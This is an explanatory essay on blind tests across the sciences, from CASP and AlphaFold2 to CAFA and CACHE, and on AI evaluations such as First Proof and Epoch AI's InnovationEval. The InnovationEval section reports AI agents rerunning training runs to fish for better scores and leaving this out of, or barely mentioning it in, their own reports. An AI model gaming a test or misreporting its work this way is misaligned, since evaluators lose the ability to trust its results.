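The experimental structures were already public when DeepMind ran the test, as with any split by date. Limiting sequence similarity also does not exclude proteins that share a fold with something in the training data, since proteins with very different sequences can have similar structures. The blind results reduce the worry about hindsight, because AlphaFold2 had already done well on proteins whose structures DeepMind could not have seen. The date split covers a wider range of proteins than CASP could.

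The larger test also showed that the program does worse when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and when a protein's shape depends largely on other chains in its complex. In both cases, users get some warning from the program's confidence scores, which track its actual accuracy reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.76 over the 10,795 chains.

The molecular replacement study by McCoy and colleagues used the same proteins as CASP14, so it confirms the accuracy of those predictions but gives little evidence about other proteins. Later crystals give more. *Crystal structure of the monocupin ring-cleaving dioxygenase 5-nitrosalicylate 1,2-dioxygenase from Bradyrhizobium sp* describes a bacterial enzyme whose structure researchers had failed to solve using related proteins, but solved easily with an AlphaFold2 prediction. The review *AlphaFold two years on* lists other such cases,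 including a protein with a new fold and one designed from scratch. Laboratories are more likely to publish successes than failures, so these cases cannot give a success rate, but they show that the program works on crystals that nobody had solved.

*AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* (Tejero, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared AlphaFold2's predictions for six small proteins with the original NMR signals. The predictions generally fitted the signals as well as the experimental structures did, or better. The researchers had stopped the program from using the proteins' own structures as templates. But laboratories had also solved all six by crystallography, apparently years before the training cutoff, so AlphaFold2 had probably been trained on the crystal structures. The T1029 result from CASP14 is stronger evidence for the same conclusion because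 those predictions were made blind, and they fitted the signals better than the published structure did.

Hryc and Baker (2022), in *AlphaFold2 and CryoEM*, tested AlphaFold2 on density maps from electron microscopy. They found that many of its structures were reasonably accurate, but warned that it can produce incorrect ones, so its predictions need checking against experimental data.

### What did not follow

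CASP14 showed no comparable advance for protein complexes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe progress since CASP13 as small. Cragnolini and colleagues looked at six complexes from electron microscopy. For five of them, no group's prediction met the minimum standard they set for a useful comparison with the map. In the sixth, a herpesvirus protein bound to an antibody, *Target highlights in CASP14* reports that no group placed the antibody correctly. Even AlphaFold2's accurate predictions of the AR9 polymerase were least accurate where the chains touch.

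The result also did not explain how proteins fold. Bouatta and colleagues cite Cyrus Levinthal's 1960s calculation that a protein could not find its shape by trying every possibility at random. A chain of 100 amino acids would need about 10^52 years, yet most single-domain proteins fold within seconds. AlphaFold2 predicts the final shape but not how the protein reaches it. Bouatta and colleagues compare AlphaFold2 to a powerful new experimental technique.

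A single predicted shape can also be misleading when a protein has several. AlphaFold2's first-choice model of the target T1024 was open to the inside of the cell, whereas a large molecule in the pore held the experimental structure open to the outside. A later study suggests that the model showed a real shape of the protein that no laboratory had yet captured, but CASP scored models only against the experimental structure.

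### The dispute over disclosure

In December 2020 nobody outside DeepMind could reproduce the result. The AlphaFold2 entry in CASP's book of abstracts was about three pages long. The conference talk described the network's general design and the public databases it used, but it gave less detail than the organisers expect of a talk, and not enough for others to rebuild the program. DeepMind promised a peer-reviewed paper and said it was working on broad access.

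The critics' complaint was fair because AlphaFold2 was trained on structures that public laboratories had spent decades determining, and CASP exists partly so that groups can learn from one another's methods. In the spring of 2021, Lupas and colleagues could describe the method only "to the extent revealed" and had to rely on the talk and other experts' interpretations.

CASP's evidence did not depend on disclosure by DeepMind, because anyone could compare the predictions with the experimental structures. But because of DeepMind's secrecy, outsiders had to take its word that the program needed little human help and that it worked on thousands of other proteins.

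DeepMind published the *Nature* paper and released the code on 15 July 2021. By then David Baker's group had built RoseTTAFold, which McCoy and colleagues describe as partly inspired by what DeepMind had revealed at CASP14. DeepMind's CASP14 talk therefore helped skilled competitors, but it didn't give them enough information to check DeepMind's own program.

### Was the problem solved?

John Moult told the conference that the structure prediction problem for single protein chains was solved. The organisers' overview is almost as strong, calling the results a solution to the classical protein folding problem, "at least for single proteins".

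Lupas and colleagues largely agree. They think the answer is yes for most proteins, as long as the protein folds and the program has access to the databases of sequences and structures. Some people object that a solution should bring understanding, or that it should work from one sequence alone, but Lupas and colleagues regard these objections as semantics. They also say that the folding problem is larger than predicting one static shape, since a protein's sequence also determines how it folds, how it moves and what it binds. They call AlphaFold2 a first step towards those goals.

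Bouatta and colleagues separate the practical problem of predicting a structure from the scientific problem of explaining how a protein chain folds into it, and credit AlphaFold2 with progress on the practical one. They also doubt that it predicts a protein's most stable shape in the cell. Because most of its training structures came from crystals, they think it is better regarded as predicting the shape a protein takes under common crystallisation conditions.

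The dependence on related sequences has practical consequences for some users. Jumper and colleagues reran AlphaFold 2 on the CASP14 proteins without two large databases that include sequences collected from soil, seawater and other environments. The average score fell by 6.1 points, and while most targets hardly changed, a few lost more than 20. Biologists will rarely notice this limit when studying a common protein family, but they may with a fast-changing viral protein.

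Accuracy also varied, with about a third of the domains scoring below 90 and five below 70. Of those five, three were parts of complexes and two had NMR reference structures. Some of the low scores came from errors in the reference structures or from shapes that neighbouring molecules impose, and in those cases the prediction may not have been wrong. Calling the problem "solved" is fair only if it means that a program can usually predict the structure of a single, ordered protein with enough known relatives, and many readers of the announcement would have understood the word without those conditions.

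## Blind tests in other sciences

CASP can run a blind test because laboratories keep producing structures that they are willing to hold back for a few weeks. Other fields often have no such supply, so organisers of blind tests there have found four ways to score predictions against answers that entrants should not have seen.

| Where the answer comes from | Tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
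| Someone already has it and withholds it | CASP, CAPRI, the crystal structure blind tests, CAGI | The answer can leak |
| Other researchers publish it after the deadline | CAFA | An untested prediction looks the same as a wrong one |
| The organisers measure it once entrants have submitted | CACHE | Every answer costs money |
| It becomes public on a schedule | CAMEO, and live forecasting contests such as M6 | Organisers have little control over difficulty |

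### CAPRI

CAPRI, CASP's sister experiment for protein complexes, began in 2001 and also covers proteins bound to molecules such as DNA. It has run joint rounds with CASP since 2014, and the two connected their computer systems for CASP16. Between joint rounds, CAPRI opens a round of its own whenever a laboratory confidentially offers an unpublished structure of a complex. Groups then have three to six weeks to submit predictions, and automated servers have at most three days.

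Lensink, Raouraoua and colleagues (2025) report on six of these rounds in *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction in the Pre‐ and Post‐AlphaFold Era*. The assessors grade each predicted interface as incorrect, acceptable, medium or high quality. They also ran AlphaFold2 on the protein targets after the rounds closed. None of the targets had been in its training data, and the assessors blocked any template released later than the target. The table counts predictions of acceptable quality or better.

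| Targets | Best entrant | AlphaFold2, run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Five from before AlphaFold2's release, scored as 15 items | 6 correct, none of high quality | 12 correct, 5 of high quality |
| Four from Round 55, after its release | 3 correct, none of high quality | 2 correct, none of high quality |

AlphaFold2 did far better than the entrants on the older targets, but they had not had access to it. By Round 55 every group had built it into its methods, and CAPRI gave everyone 25 AlphaFold2 structures for each target. Round 55 therefore compared AlphaFold2 alone with AlphaFold2 combined with other tools. Three of the four targets also involved antibodies, which AlphaFold2 handles badly. For one antibody bound to a human immune protein, all 25 AlphaFold2 structures were wrong, yet six groups, including an automatic server, submitted predictions of medium quality. Four targets are too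 few to measure how much other methods add, but the rerun on old targets alone would have suggested that they add nothing.

CAPRI also runs a scoring contest, which separates producing a good structure from recognising one. Entrants may submit up to 100 structures per target. The organisers shuffle them, remove the names and ask groups to pick ten. For the same antibody complex, the pool held 1,696 structures, of which 26 were acceptable or better and only one was of high quality. The group that produced that structure had ranked it 34th among its own, and no scorer picked it. This target would count as a success in a retrospective test that reports the best of many candidates.

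CAPRI keeps CASP's secrecy and deadlines but separates assessors from entrants less strictly. Guillaume Brysbaert, who co-wrote the assessment, also appears 17th in its ranking of entrants. The ranking follows a fixed formula, which leaves little room for favouritism.

### Crystal structures of small molecules

Many organic compounds can pack into crystals in more than one way. The different forms, called polymorphs, matter to drug companies because one may dissolve much better than another. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC) has organised blind tests of crystal structure prediction since 1999, using compounds whose structures are not yet public. Most entrants generate many possible packings, calculate the energy of each, and predict that the one with the lowest energy will form.

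The seventh test, with seven compounds, ran from October 2020 to June 2022. According to *Genarris 3.0*, a paper by one of the teams, it had two phases. In the first, entrants received only a diagram of each molecule and had to generate the observed crystal structure. In the second, they ranked lists of structures that the CCDC supplied.

In the first five blind tests of crystal structure prediction, entrants could submit only three structures per compound, so a group might have found the right one and left it out. The results therefore didn't separate skill at finding structures from skill at ranking them. Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues (2024), in *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction*, describe how the field moved to comparing whole sets of predicted structures. After the third test, Bouke van Eijck compared the entrants' sets for two small molecules and found that most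 structures from one method were missing from the others. All the searches must therefore have missed many plausible crystals. Someone who tests a program on a known crystal can easily overlook such gaps, because the search appears to have worked once it finds the known structure.

In the fourth test, Marcus Neumann, Frank Leusen and John Kendrick calculated energies with a quantum-mechanical method, corrected for the weak attraction between molecules. For all four compounds, the crystal with the lowest calculated energy was the real one. A method that was right half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of doing this. When researchers later applied the method to the first three tests, it ranked the real crystal first for eight of ten compounds. The answers to those tests were already known, but the method had first succeeded in a blind test, so tuning to known answers is a less likely explanation.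 By the fifth test many groups had adopted similar methods, according to the companion paper on ranking by Hunnisett, Francia and colleagues (2024).

The CCDC keeps CASP's main conditions but runs its tests much less often, with only seven in more than two decades. Polymorphs typically differ in energy by only 1 to 2 kilojoules per mole, while common quantum methods have errors of about 3. The reference is also less complete than a protein structure, because it includes only the crystals that someone has managed to grow. If a program ranks a crystal form that no one has grown first, the program may be wrong, or it may have found one that will be grown years later.

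### Effects of genetic variants

CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, tests predictions of how changes in DNA affect a protein or a person. CASP's co-founder John Moult co-wrote its overview, *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* (Jain, Bakolitsa and colleagues, 2024). CAGI keeps the answers hidden, as CASP does, but the kind of answer varies by challenge. Predictors may have to estimate a mutated enzyme's activity in one challenge and make a diagnosis in another, so no single scale like GDT_TS can track progress across rounds.

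In the sixth edition, a laboratory repeatedly measured the effects of 28 variants of the gene STK11 found in lung cancers. This allowed the assessors to calculate a ceiling for the scores, as the CASP16 assessors did for binding strength. *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants* reports that the best entrant and three of five publicly available programs came close to this ceiling at separating variants that destroy the protein's function from harmless ones. Without the repeated measurements, the assessors could have mistaken the remaining errors for faults in the programs. With only 28 variants, though, the test could not have detected small differences between the programs.

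Another challenge used the genomes of families with rare diseases. According to *Critical assessment of variant prioritization methods for rare disease diagnosis*, entrants trained on 35 families whose disease had a known cause, then looked for the cause in 30 others. Doctors had already found it in 14 of the 30, but not in the other 16. Including unsolved families makes the task more like clinical practice, where fewer than half of patients get an answer. But the assessors had no answers to score against for those families, so confirming a correct prediction would take further research.

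### Waiting for the answer

In CAFA, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, organisers publish a large set of protein sequences, and entrants predict what each protein does, using a standard vocabulary of functions. After the deadline, the organisers wait for laboratories around the world to publish new findings, then score the predictions for the proteins those findings cover. The fourth round, CAFA4, involved 148 methods from 70 groups and 46,205 proteins. Its five-year wait was the longest yet, as Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues (2026) report in *On the state of protein function prediction*.

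This design needs no special arrangement with laboratories and can cover far more proteins than CASP. But predictors are more likely to have access to the answers, because a finding may enter a database years after it is published. In *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment*, Gillis and Pavlidis (2013) independently analysed the first CAFA and found that many of the most informative predictions were "post-dictions" already documented in the literature.

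Missing findings also create a bias. Suppose a set of proteins has 100 functions in total. One program makes 100 predictions, of which 80 are right, and another makes 50, all of them right. A common score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of functions that the program found). If all the functions were known, the first program would score 0.80 and the second 0.67. But if laboratories have confirmed only a random 20 of the functions by the evaluation date, and the organisers count every unconfirmed prediction as an error, the programs score about 0.27 and 0.29 on average, which puts the second program ahead.

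| | Bold program | Cautious program |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 100 | 50 |
| Actually correct | 80 | 50 |
| Score if all 100 functions were known | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Confirmed by the evaluation date | 16 | 10 |
| Score on the evaluation date | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The better program scores lower, because incomplete knowledge reduces precision but leaves recall unchanged. Laboratories also tend to test functions they already suspect, often because a protein resembles a known one, and this favours programs that rely on resemblance. Gillis and Pavlidis found that standard methods of comparing sequences had a dominant effect on the first CAFA's results.

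A longer wait reduces the bias, but by the time CAFA4's results appeared, the programs it had tested were at least five years old. CAFA3 tried to reduce the bias by having laboratories screen the whole genomes of a fungus and a bacterium for genes involved in movement and in forming biofilms (sticky layers of cells). When a laboratory tests every gene, a negative result is evidence against a prediction. *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* reports new findings for more than 1,000 genes. It also reports that predictions of what proteins do had improved slightly since earlier rounds, but predictions of where in the cell they work had not.

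CAFA4 found clear improvement in all these areas, though several programs from CAFA2 and CAFA3 still reached the top ten in many comparisons. It also separately scored proteins that had known functions before the deadline and gained more afterwards, and programs did worse on these. Biologists face this task when they know one function of a protein and want to find others.

### Measuring the answer

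CACHE, the Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments, tests methods of finding small molecules that bind to a chosen protein, an early step in developing many drugs. Each team chooses up to 100 compounds, usually from a commercial catalogue of billions, and a laboratory measures whether they bind. Teams with promising compounds may then choose up to 50 similar ones for a second round of tests. If several related compounds bind, the first result is less likely to have come from a faulty sample or misleading signal.

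Before CACHE, nearly all the evidence on how often such searches succeed came from published case studies, which often report that more than 20 per cent of tested compounds bind. In *The Last Mile Problem*, Wang, Hentabli and colleagues (2026) argue that survivorship bias has inflated these rates, because researchers almost never publish failed searches. CACHE publishes the results for every compound.

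The table's compound counts come from Steinmann Group's *CACHE Challenge #1* (2024) for the first round, Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues' *CACHE Challenge #3* (2026) for the third, and CACHE for the last two. The numbers of successful teams in the first two rounds come from Wang and colleagues. Standards for a convincing compound varied between rounds.

| Round and target | Compounds tested | Promising after the first tests | Share | Teams with convincing compounds |
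|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: LRRK2, linked to Parkinson's disease | 1,955 | 73 | 3.7% | 7 |
| 2: Nsp13, a coronavirus enzyme | 1,957 | about 14 | 0.7% | 5 |
| 3: Mac1, a coronavirus enzyme | 1,739 | 28 | 1.6% | 9 |
| 4: CBLB, a cancer immunotherapy target | 1,688 | 10 | 0.6% | 2 |
| 5: MCHR1, linked to obesity | 1,455 | 44 | 3.0% | 9 |

These shares are far below 20 per cent, though they may still be better than unguided screening. An earlier contest allows a closer comparison because its organisers used the same threshold as a previous laboratory screen of the same enzyme. *A prospective compound screening contest identified broader inhibitors for Sirtuin 1* reports that 4 of the 3,192 compounds chosen by entrants met the threshold (0.13 per cent), compared with 58 of 147,000 in the screen (0.04 per cent). The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the two studies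 used different compounds and conditions.

CACHE's third round also exposed a weakness that tests on known compounds tend to hide. The organisers asked for compounds with a new chemical core, and over 85 per cent of the submissions were chemically novel. But 27 of the 28 promising compounds shared the core of known binders, which imitates part of the enzyme's natural partner. Either the catalogue held few alternatives or the methods could not find them. Herasymenko and colleagues soaked all 1,739 compounds into crystals of Mac1 and saw 44 bind. One of the 44 had a different core and kept the most important contacts, but bound too weakly to measure. The team concludes that the catalogue contains other types of binder, but that the methods failed to find potent ones. Only half of the 44 had shown clear binding in the other measurements, so even experiments done for the test can miss binders.

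Each CACHE team proposes different compounds, so, unlike in CASP, the teams do not all answer the same question. To give them a common question, the organisers pool all the compounds and ask each team to pick out the binders without seeing the results. In the fifth round, one team with no successful compounds of its own scored 48.4 on the pooled list, while the Ukrainian company Chemspace, whose best compound had ranked fourth, scored 40.2. As in CAPRI, finding good candidates and recognising them seem to be partly separate skills.

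Entry to CACHE is also more restricted than entry to CASP. Applicants review one another's plans anonymously, and only about 25 teams take part. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Conscience, the Canadian non-profit that runs CACHE, says that only the top three teams lose their anonymity automatically. A company can therefore fail without being publicly identified, which probably encourages entry but gives users less information about particular products.

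The main obstacle is cost. Conscience's *CACHE Challenges* values the testing at about CA$100,000 per team, which comes to CA$2.4 million for the fifth round's 24 teams, or roughly CA$1,200 per compound tested. Conscience estimates that entrants who reach the second stage spend about US$100,000 of their own money, including salaries.

### Five rounds without a breakthrough

Conscience hopes that CACHE will prepare the way for an AI breakthrough in drug discovery. When it announced the fifth round's results in *CACHE Challenge #5 reveals multiple paths to success against a hard-to-target GPCR* (2026), it acknowledged that "no single breakthrough has yet emerged". Herasymenko and colleagues similarly wrote after the third round that machine learning adds to physics-based methods but does not consistently beat them.

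The test's design may be part of the reason. Each round has a new protein, and the organisers deliberately vary how much researchers already know about it. The share of successful compounds therefore varies with the target, so it can't be used to draw a trend line like CASP's. Feedback is also slow. The fifth round opened in December 2023, and Conscience announced its results on 18 August 2026, two weeks before the first predictions for the eighth round were due.

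A blind test can also produce too few successes to compare methods. CACHE dropped the pooled comparison in its fourth round because laboratories had confirmed only three active compounds among 1,688. A team picking 100 of these compounds at random would have had about a one in six chance of including at least one of the three. With 23 teams guessing this way, about four would have seemed to succeed.

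The crystal structure tests had fewer targets but a clearer result, because one method got all four compounds right and other groups could copy it. No CACHE method has stood out in this way, perhaps because finding binders is harder. A blind test can show which methods work, but researchers still have to invent them. For example, CASP's contact predictions barely improved for 14 years before they improved sharply.

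### Answers that arrive on a schedule

CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation) tests structure prediction servers every week. The PDB publishes the sequences of its next entries on Saturdays and the structures on the following Wednesday, so the servers have four days to make predictions. *Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn (CAMEO)* describes testing on 20 protein targets a week, or more than 1,000 a year, far more than in a CASP round.

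Like CASP, CAMEO has recorded deadlines and hidden structures, but it has no human groups or outside assessors. It also can't control what laboratories say in advance, so a preprint may already describe a structure. Its targets are limited to what the PDB is about to release. To find the interesting cases, it compares new entries with old ones by sequence and labels the new ones easy, medium or hard. *Beyond Single Chains* explains that a complex may qualify even if the PDB holds a close relative of every chain, as long as those chains have not appeared together before.

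Developers in CAMEO can adjust their servers after each week's scores without learning the next answers, unlike entrants who repeatedly query one hidden test set. The targets also stay current, whereas a fixed benchmark loses value once new programs train on its structures. CAMEO publishes many scores but no single ranking, and its automatic measures work without the manual division of proteins that CASP needs.

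In financial forecasting the answers are even more secure, since nobody can leak next month's share prices. The M6 contest, sixth in a series started by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, asked entrants to forecast the relative performance of 100 traded assets and to say how they would invest. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports that entrants struggled to forecast accurately and had great difficulty beating the market consistently. Tests on past prices can easily make this look less difficult, because a researcher can try many strategies and report the one that would have made money.

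In M6, there was also only a limited connection between the entrants' forecasts and their investment decisions. Scoring the forecasts alone would not have shown this, just as GDT_TS alone does not show whether a predicted structure can be used to solve a crystal structure.

M6 lacks CASP's ability to choose varied and difficult targets. Its 100 assets all trade in the same world economy and many rise and fall together, so they provide much less evidence than 100 unrelated proteins would. Luck can also produce convincing winners. If 100 teams with no skill each had an even chance of beating the market every month, about seven would beat it in at least nine months out of twelve.

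## AI systems tested on answers they could not have seen

General AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained on much of the public internet, so their training data may include the answers to any published test. Since 2025, several groups have tested these models on questions whose answers the models could not have seen, in mathematics, machine learning research, protein design and forecasting. The groups obtained the answers in much the same ways as organisers of blind tests in other sciences, but their rules about who judges the results vary more.

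### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. The organisers keep the problems secret until the exam, so a system that attempts them straight afterwards cannot have learned the answers. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six. OpenAI's model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, according to the technology news site The Sociable, and DeepMind's scored the same.

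The Olympiad coordinators who mark the students' papers also marked DeepMind's answers. OpenAI chose its own graders, three former medallists who had to agree on the marks. It published the proofs, so any mathematician could check them, much as anyone can rescore a CASP prediction. But a company that appoints its own graders can withhold a poor result, whereas CASP publishes the scores of every group that submits.

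According to the introduction to Tamara Kolda's essay *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, results like these had attracted wide publicity that supported exaggerated predictions about AI. A group of mathematicians, including Kolda, responded by setting up First Proof, a test that uses problems from their own research.

### First Proof's unpublished problems

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published in *First Proof* ten questions that had come up in their work. They had solved all ten but had not published the answers, which they kept encrypted until 13 February. For about a week, anyone could try the questions with any AI system.

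Encryption kept the answers secret, but the organisers could not tell how much help people had given their systems, and they did not grade the solutions. According to The Sociable, the organisers' own trials with models including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but expert reviewers found only two of them correct.

The organisers ran the next two batches as formal tests.

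| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Anyone who wished to | The organisers | The organisers |
| Systems tested | No fixed number | 4 | 5 |
| Who judged the answers | Informal online discussion | About 30 referees | About 30 referees |
| Problems solved by at least one system | 2 in the organisers' own trials | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

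*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June test. Mathematicians in ten fields each supplied a problem with a complete proof that had never appeared in public. They agreed not to discuss it with any AI system beforehand, except through a service that does not keep the questions, and not to work for AI companies between March and September. Another expert checked each proof. The contributors also recorded in advance how new the argument was and how hard they thought the problem was, so nobody could adjust these judgements after seeing which problems the systems solved.

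In April, the contributors tested the candidate problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. They dropped two problems after the trials revealed routes to the answers that they had missed. In one case, a model's response immediately reduced the problem to a published result, and in the other, a model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. Removing problems that current models can solve makes those models look worse, just as CASP17's preference for proteins that AlphaFold 3 predicts poorly makes AlphaFold 3 look worse. The effect here was probably small because only two problems were removed.

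The organisers then ran each system on their own cloud servers, giving it all ten problems and 24 hours to work without human help. Each system had to consist of open-source code that called publicly available models, and its makers had to let First Proof publish the code, output and logs. First Proof could be nearly certain that nobody had intervened, but it could not test models that companies had not released. CASP, by contrast, accepts predictions from secret programs, but cannot see whether a person changed a server's prediction.

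OpenAI entered its model ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without additions. The other three entrants were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, divide the work and check the results. A team from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University entered ProofCouncil, and teams at UCLA and Princeton entered the other two.

### Judging a proof

The organisers gave each solution a random animal name and sent it to two or three referees in its field, who met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. It was hard to choose between minor and major revisions when a proof had a gap. The organisers told referees to choose "minor" only if they were so sure an expert could repair the gap that they would not need to check the repair. A correct and comprehensible solution received at least "minor revisions",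 however badly written.

The systems produced 39 solutions, one fewer than planned because of a technical fault. For seven problems, at least one solution was flawless or needed only minor revisions. For two more, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry. Nature reported that this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

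The referees did not know which system had written a solution, but the editors who combined their reports into the final verdict did. In CASP, the people who rank the groups see only group numbers. The editors published all the reports with their reasoning, so readers can look for verdicts that differ from the referees' views.

The roles of contributor and referee also overlapped. Richard Schwartz of Brown University supplied a problem related to his theorem about paper Möbius bands, published in 2025. One referee, evidently Schwartz, complained that a solution cited other papers on the subject but "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". The solution still received a passing grade.

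Schwartz's problem also shows that an unpublished answer can have a published near-copy. The problem was to prove a result similar to a published theorem but about a different kind of map, so that nobody could apply the theorem directly. Three systems solved it, all by translating Schwartz's published proof, and two of them even reused its labels without citing it. Schwartz had estimated that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who did not might need years. The published proof served the same purpose as a template in CASP, so success on this problem is better evidence that a system can recognise and adapt a proof than that it can find one.

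Stronger evidence came from a problem about an equation with random noise, which had taken its contributors four to five weeks to solve. One system solved it correctly with a new method that impressed the referees.

Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov contributed another problem, to which they had only part of the answer. It asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds. They could prove the inequality for probabilities up to 10^-46, and suspected that a full answer might be as hard as a conjecture that has been open in part for almost 40 years. They considered the link with this conjecture their main idea, and ProofCouncil's solution did not include it. But the solution proved the inequality for other values, including a family that appears to be new, and all three referees recommended only minor revisions. A formula like GDT_TS could not have scored this answer, because the reference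 solution did not contain it.

Checking proofs was slow. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof, described one of the main findings as "how hard it is to check these solutions", according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. The AI solutions tended to spell out routine steps and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the result they needed. The UCLA harness's solution to the probability problem depended on a statement that the referees disproved with a counterexample. Checking these 39 proofs took about 30 experts, whereas a computer can score thousands of predicted structures without expert help.

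### The October results

First Proof (2026) published the results of its third batch on 14 October. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, ignoring faults in writing and citation. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, which implies that they solved seven and five respectively in June. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* had given the best system's June result as "six or seven".

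| System | June: solved | June: cost | October: solved | October: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 7 | $3,186 | 9 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 | $117 | 7 | $36 |
| Harness using the open-weight model Kimi K3 | not tested | not tested | 0 | about $2,000 |

Both October systems used newer models. OpenAI's used GPT-6 Astra, and ProofCouncil's used a mixture that included it. They were probably better than the June systems, but solving two more problems is weak evidence by itself. A system with a constant 80 per cent chance of solving each problem would, about one time in five, solve at least two more problems in one batch than in the previous one. The October problems could also have been easier or harder than the June ones. CASP assessors adjust for differences in difficulty between rounds by using a standard program such as ColabFold as a baseline. First Proof's *Third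 Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems, none of which was an unchanged June entrant, so there was no such baseline.

The result for Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, could also reflect either the model or its harness. All of its submissions contained major errors, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. But the test included only one harness built on Kimi K3 and no run of the model alone. ProofCouncil's lead of two problems over GPT-6 Astra suggests that a harness can matter a good deal, and a badly designed one could make a model look worse. Still, a score of zero out of ten is hard to attribute to the harness alone. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

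The October batch introduced negative marks for wrong answers. If a correct proof earned one point and a wrong one lost a point, submitting a proof would raise a system's score on average only if the proof was more likely right than wrong. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left some problems unanswered. CASP has no equivalent penalty for a confident error, though the floor assessors choose for z-scores has a similar effect on risk-taking.

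Like CASP, First Proof takes money from companies with an interest in its results. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave unrestricted donations and had systems in the October test. The organisers say this money pays for the problems and the referees, and that in June none of it went to board members. Because the funders include two rival companies, foundations and a US defence research agency, no single company can decide whether the next batch takes place.

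### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) and a shorter article of the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026) describe InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The test measures whether an AI agent can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers published recently. That method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper came out in January 2026, after the training data ended for the two main models in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

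This is a split by date, since the answer was public and Epoch's researchers knew it. The models could not look it up because Epoch cut off their internet access. Each model received 3,000 GPU-hours and had to beat a strong existing method.

Epoch reported each result as a share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. In an invented example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would achieve 15 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent, while Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's share would be 35 per cent on a more generous reading, but its method made training significantly slower, and the 15 per cent figure compares the methods after similar amounts of time.

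Both models also reran nearly identical training runs to get a better score through random variation. Repeated scoring on a secret test creates the same problem, but here the agent also wrote the report. Fable 5's records describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch's researchers found the reruns by reading the transcripts and excluded the gains, which would have been wrongly counted as progress if the researchers had accepted the agents' own figures.

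Models that came out before Epoch finished its report had probably trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not credit SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but gave up after several poor results. Neither fully solved the task. For these models, the test measured how well they could carry out a known idea, so Epoch will need a new paper to test invention again.

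The comparison with humans is harsher on the agents than it looks, because Epoch chose a paper that had already succeeded, while many human projects of similar size find nothing worth publishing. A researcher given the same baseline and computing time might often score well below 100 per cent too. The test measures how far the agents fell short of one successful result. Comparing them with a typical researcher would require people to attempt the same task.

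### Agents judged by the authors of unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions whose answers were unpublished. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other how to detect changes in data that may mislead a model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credits, and internet access. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

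The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personalities 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. They started with hypotheses similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small tests and settled for weak negative results. The agent on the second question tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Both agents stopped before spending half of their model budget.

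The reviewers were co-authors of the study and had spent months on the same questions. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. The CASP equivalent would be a laboratory that had solved a structure grading the predictions by eye, knowing who made them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these biases, and add that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

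Some of the evidence does not depend on the reviewers. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. This is weaker evidence, because both papers were poor and the researchers could not tell whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one. They also repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw many of the same failures. They have published the full records for one project, and must wait for the other paper to become public before publishing the rest.

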